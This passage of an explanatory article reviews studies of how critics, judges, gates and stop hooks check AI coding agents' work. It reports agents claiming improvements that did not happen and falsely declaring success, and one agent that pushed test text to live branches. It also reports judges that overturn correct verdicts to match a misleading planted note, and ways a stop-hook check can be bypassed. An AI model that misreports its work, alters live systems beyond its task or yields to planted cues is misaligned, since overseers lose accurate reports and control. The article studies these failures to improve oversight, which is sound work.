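| Independent review | +5.9 to +9.5 | 1.13–1.25× | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.00–1.04× | +13.2 to +23.8 |

The rejection gates sent the same message every time without checking the work, so the message was false whenever the agent had already succeeded. Agents still solved more tasks because the message made them keep working, typically for another 12 to 19 steps on Terminal-Bench, depending on the model.

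This also helps explain the cost. A rejection gate sends back every piece of work, while a critic sends back only the work it flags. The critic, Qwen3.7-Plus, also cost less than a quarter as much per output token as Qwen3.7-Max.

The gains vary widely between models. On the visual tasks, one design's average lead of 21.2 points falls to about 11 without Qwen3.8-Max, the model on which it led by 82.8. Single-model results on the coding tasks are noisy, because one more solved attempt can raise a score by over a point. The researchers also chose the coding tasks partly by how often agents already solved them, so the gains may differ on an ordinary workload.

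### A repair and a breakage

In one task, Qwen3.7-Max had to translate a program from COBOL, an old language for business software, into Python. It tested its version on valid and invalid transactions, found no errors and declared success. The critic then tried a transaction that took an account balance below zero. The COBOL program stored the balance without a minus sign, but the Python program wrote one, which made the record one character too long. The agent reproduced the mismatch, corrected it and passed the benchmark's tests. In a run without a critic, the same model also compared the two programs and declared success, but it failed the tests.

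The critic helped by trying a case that the agent had missed, but an agent can sometimes find such a case itself if it has to keep working. MiniMax-M2.5 wrote a search pattern for dates in log files that missed any date before the IP address. In one run, a critic exposed the fault with a test line. In another, the agent found the same fault after a rejection message that contained no information about it.

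Extra checking can also break finished work. Another task required a server that publishes the branches of a code repository as web pages. After a gate prompted Kimi-K2.7-Code to recheck its work, the agent pushed test text to the live branches and left it there, so the final tests failed. In the ordinary run, the agent restored the required text and passed. A runtime can reduce this risk by having the agent test a copy, or by saving the finished version before the recheck.

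### More rounds and more critics

After a single review, the runtime accepts the agent's next version without checking whether the repair worked. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested further rounds, in which the critic examines the revised work. They also tested panels of critics that review the same version separately. If any critic objects, the agent receives all the objections together and revises once.

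| Review on Terminal-Bench | Tasks solved | Average cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| One critic, one round | 62.7% | $0.47 |
| One critic, up to two rounds | 65.6% | $0.61 |
| Two critics, one round | 64.4% | $0.60 |
| One critic, up to four rounds | 66.1% | $0.77 |
| Four critics, one round | 65.8% | $0.62 |

Most of the gain from extra rounds came from the second one. Four critics did nearly as well as four rounds and cost 19% less, because the agent resumed work only once.

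More review did not help every model. Allowing a second round of review raised Qwen3.7-Max from 59.5% to 70.2% but lowered Kimi-K2.7-Code from 60.7% to 58.3%. Each extra critic on a panel can catch another fault, but it can also raise a false alarm that gives the agent a reason to change correct work.

### Same gate, different evidence

Zhang and colleagues advise against asking an agent to recheck its own work at the end, because the gains are small for the resources it uses. Orzechowski and colleagues had success with a file-copying gate that also acts when an agent tries to finish. These findings are compatible because the two kinds of gate supply different evidence. Zhang and colleagues' gates only add a message, so any new evidence has to come from the agent's own checks. The file-copying gate reads the storage service and doesn't accept the task as complete until the file is there.

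The studies also measure different things. Zhang and colleagues counted how many more tasks agents solved, and even their single-review critics could not reject the revised work. Their results show which feedback improves the work, but not how far a user can trust a critic's approval.

Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, kept the agent the same and varied the evidence available to the gate, which accepted or undid each of the agent's changes. The agent edited a small web app to get more visitors to sign up. A simulator, which the agent could not reach, calculated the number of sign-ups from features such as the page's size and the number of steps.

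The first gate relied on the agent's report. The second used a stronger model as a judge, which read the files, the latest changes and its own earlier verdicts. The judge was instructed to demand evidence and reject by default. The third gate accepted a change only if simulated sign-ups rose. Each gate was tested in three runs of six cycles, for a total of 54 cycles.

The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but 56% of the changes did not raise sign-ups. The table converts the published percentages into counts.

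| Gate's evidence | Unhelpful changes accepted | Improvements accepted | Final sign-ups (start: 33.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's report | 10 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 76.7 |
| Judge reading the files | 4 of 10 | 5 of 8 | 86.7 |
| Simulated sign-ups | 0 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 113.0 |

The third gate makes no errors because it uses the same measurement that defines an improvement. One of the judge's errors was to accept a new banner and list of benefits as a clean, helpful change, but sign-ups fell by 23. The judge could see from the files what had changed on the page, but not how visitors would respond.

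In a second task, success meant meeting five written requirements, such as a form with exactly three steps. The same judge made no errors, because the files contained everything it needed. The gate that relied on the agent's report still accepted every change, including the half that achieved nothing.

This is a small pilot with one agent model and simulated visitors whose responses followed rules the researchers wrote, so the size of the effect may not carry over to real websites. An outside measurement can also reward the wrong thing. When the agent removed email verification, the simulator counted seven more sign-ups. The judge had rejected this change because it would let in unverified users, and many businesses would agree.

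### Judges that find the evidence and ignore it

A judge with tools can gather outside evidence itself, but it may still give a verdict that contradicts what it finds. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested four models as judges of finished agent runs. The judges could read the transcript, run code, query databases and inspect files. Each model judged about 980 runs from five datasets, and ordinary programs or tests determined the right answers.

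Each judge first gave three verdicts on every run, and the researchers took the majority. They then repeated this with a note saying that a domain expert had reviewed the run and confidently reached the opposite conclusion. The table shows how often this note overturned a correct verdict. The last column shows what each judge's accuracy would be if such notes appeared only on the runs it had judged correctly.

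| Judge | Accuracy without notes | Correct verdicts overturned | Accuracy with misleading notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.3% | 287 of 747 (38%) | 47.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7% | 78 of 731 (11%) | 66.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.1% | 169 of 707 (24%) | 54.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70.5% | 196 of 691 (28%) | 50.5% |

The judge that was most accurate without notes became the least accurate when given them. In one case, an agent had to move 200 customer records into a database. The judge confirmed that all 200 were there with the right details, but then marked the run as failed, writing, "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence."

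A separate panel of models classified the overturned verdicts, including some from other kinds of rating. In 67% of Sonnet's cases and 75% of Opus's, the judge had investigated, reached the right conclusion and then reversed it to match the note. Sonnet and Opus changed correct verdicts more often in longer investigations, although those may have been harder cases. The smaller models more often stopped investigating too early or invented a reason to agree.

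Even a note whose writer admitted to only skimming the run overturned 8% of correct verdicts. In a real system, such a note could come from a reviewer or from a cheaper model that screens the work first.

The wording of a note also affects how many errors a judge reports. In a test with Sonnet 4.6, Brown and colleagues added a note listing possible errors to runs that had failed. The judge marked 46% to 65% of the error types it had not reported before when the note described them as present, compared with 22% to 24% when the note was worded as an instruction to check for them. A runtime that passes on an earlier finding should therefore present it as something to check.

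Telling Sonnet to distrust earlier reviews and decide from the evidence reduced the share of correct verdicts overturned (from 18% to 5%), but also the share of wrong verdicts that a note corrected (from 30% to 12%). The researchers wrote this instruction knowing what kind of note the judge would see, so it may work less well against other misleading cues. Withholding all earlier reviews would also prevent some helpful corrections, because about a third of them came from a new check that the note had prompted.

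### What reviewers can share

A second reviewer adds little evidence if it tends to make the same mistakes as the first, which can happen when the two share a model, a context or a premise. Similarly, repeated tests add little when they miss the same faults.

Models with similar training may overlook similar faults or favor their own work. On two datasets where Sonnet 4.6 had produced the runs, it changed fewer verdicts than Opus 4.7, and Brown and colleagues suggest that self-preference might explain the difference. But Sonnet also changed fewer verdicts on the other three datasets, so it may just defer less.

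Zhang and colleagues used the same Qwen model as the critic throughout, so they could not directly test whether the critic should come from a different model family than the agent. Their indirect evidence is mixed. On Terminal-Bench, the critic helped the two Qwen agents more than the others, but on SWE-bench Verified it helped them less than average.

A critic can review only the agent's changes or also read the agent's transcript. The transcript shows which checks the agent skipped and how it interpreted unclear requirements, but it exposes the critic to the agent's arguments that the work is correct. Zhang and colleagues tested both options with two sets of instructions. "Task-first" critics started from the requirements, while "claim-guided" critics also tried to disprove what the agent had assumed or claimed.

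| Tasks | Critic's approach | Changes only | Changes and transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | Claim-guided | +5.9 | +8.4 |
| Terminal-Bench | Task-first | +6.9 | +9.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Claim-guided | +5.1 | +6.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Task-first | +6.6 | +3.9 |
| Visual tasks | Claim-guided | +21.2 | +13.2 |
| Visual tasks, critic must view the result | Claim-guided | +23.8 | +21.6 |

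Transcripts helped the critic on Terminal-Bench, perhaps because those tasks often involve services and settings that a list of code changes doesn't fully describe. They didn't help consistently elsewhere, and they raised the critic's cost by 29% to 43% on the two coding benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues recommend giving the critic the task and the changes by default.

If the judge sees the transcript, a false verdict in it may sway the judge. In Brown and colleagues' experiment, such a verdict moved the judge about half as much as one in the standing instructions. In repeated reviews, the critic's own earlier verdict could have a similar influence. Zhang and colleagues told the critic to give that verdict no authority and to derive the requirements again from the task.

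A reviewer that uses a different model and a fresh context can still repeat an error if it relies on the same mistaken description of the task. Zhang and colleagues instructed their critic to work out the expected answer independently and consider whether it had repeated the agent's mistake. These instructions can help the critic find a faulty calculation, but they can't supply a requirement that the user left out.

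### Separating building from grading

Anthropic describes an agent system that builds whole web applications from a short request. A planner agent expands the request into a specification, a generator agent builds the application, and an evaluator agent grades it. In the first version, the generator and evaluator agreed before each stage on what "done" would mean. The agreement for one stage, a level editor for games, had 27 criteria.

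The evaluator then clicked through the running application in a browser, as a user would, and checked the database. Each area, such as functionality or visual design, had a minimum score. If any score was too low, the stage failed and the generator received a list of faults.

Anthropic also tried to make taste easier to grade. It asked the evaluator about design quality, originality, craft and functionality instead of whether a page was beautiful, and gave it worked examples of scores. Later versions of a page tended to be better, but the engineer sometimes preferred a middle version to the final one. The criteria also influenced the designs, and a phrase about "museum quality" made them look more alike.

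Separating the roles did not by itself make the evaluator strict. In early runs, it found real faults, then rated them unimportant and approved the work. The engineer repeatedly compared the evaluator's decisions with their own and revised its instructions. According to Anthropic, this was much easier than making the generator critical of its own work. The evaluator still missed some faults, especially in features deep in the application.

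In one comparison using Claude Opus 4.5, a single agent built a game maker whose characters did not respond to the controls. The full system, which added a planner and an evaluator, produced a playable game but cost over 20 times as much. This is only one example, and it doesn't separate the evaluator's effect from the planner's.

With the newer Opus 4.6, the evaluator graded the work only after a complete build. It still caught important gaps, such as a record button in a music program that switched on but didn't capture any sound. But it added unnecessary cost on tasks the generator could already do reliably. Anthropic concludes that an evaluator is worth its cost when the model can't do the task reliably alone.

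### Scripts, models and agents as stop hooks

Developers can use a hook to add their own completion check to Claude Code. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* defines hooks as commands, model prompts, subagents and other handlers that run automatically at set points. A stop hook runs when Claude has finished responding, before the turn ends. It can either let Claude stop or block the stop and give a reason, which Claude receives as its next instruction.

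The developer codingwithroby, in *The Stop Hook That Won’t Let Claude Lie to You*, compares three kinds of check:

- A **script** can run the tests itself and block the stop if they fail. This produces new evidence, but only about what the tests cover.
- A **model**, by default Anthropic's small model Haiku, can read the transcript and judge whether the work is complete. It can notice that Claude never ran the tests it reported, but like the transcript judge in the file-copying study, it may reject correct work for lack of evidence.
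- An **agent** can run commands before it decides. Anthropic still labels this option experimental, and such an agent could have the same weakness as Brown and colleagues' judges.

The check also needs a precise question. "Is the work complete?" leaves too much to the model's judgment, whereas a script can determine whether the requested files changed and the tests passed.

Anthropic marks a stop attempt that follows an earlier block, and its sample script lets Claude finish if the mark is present, which prevents endless blocking. codingwithroby's version checks for the mark before running the tests, so after one failure Claude can finish on its next attempt even if the tests still fail. A safer script would run the tests every time, count its blocks, and end the run as "unverified" once it reached a limit.
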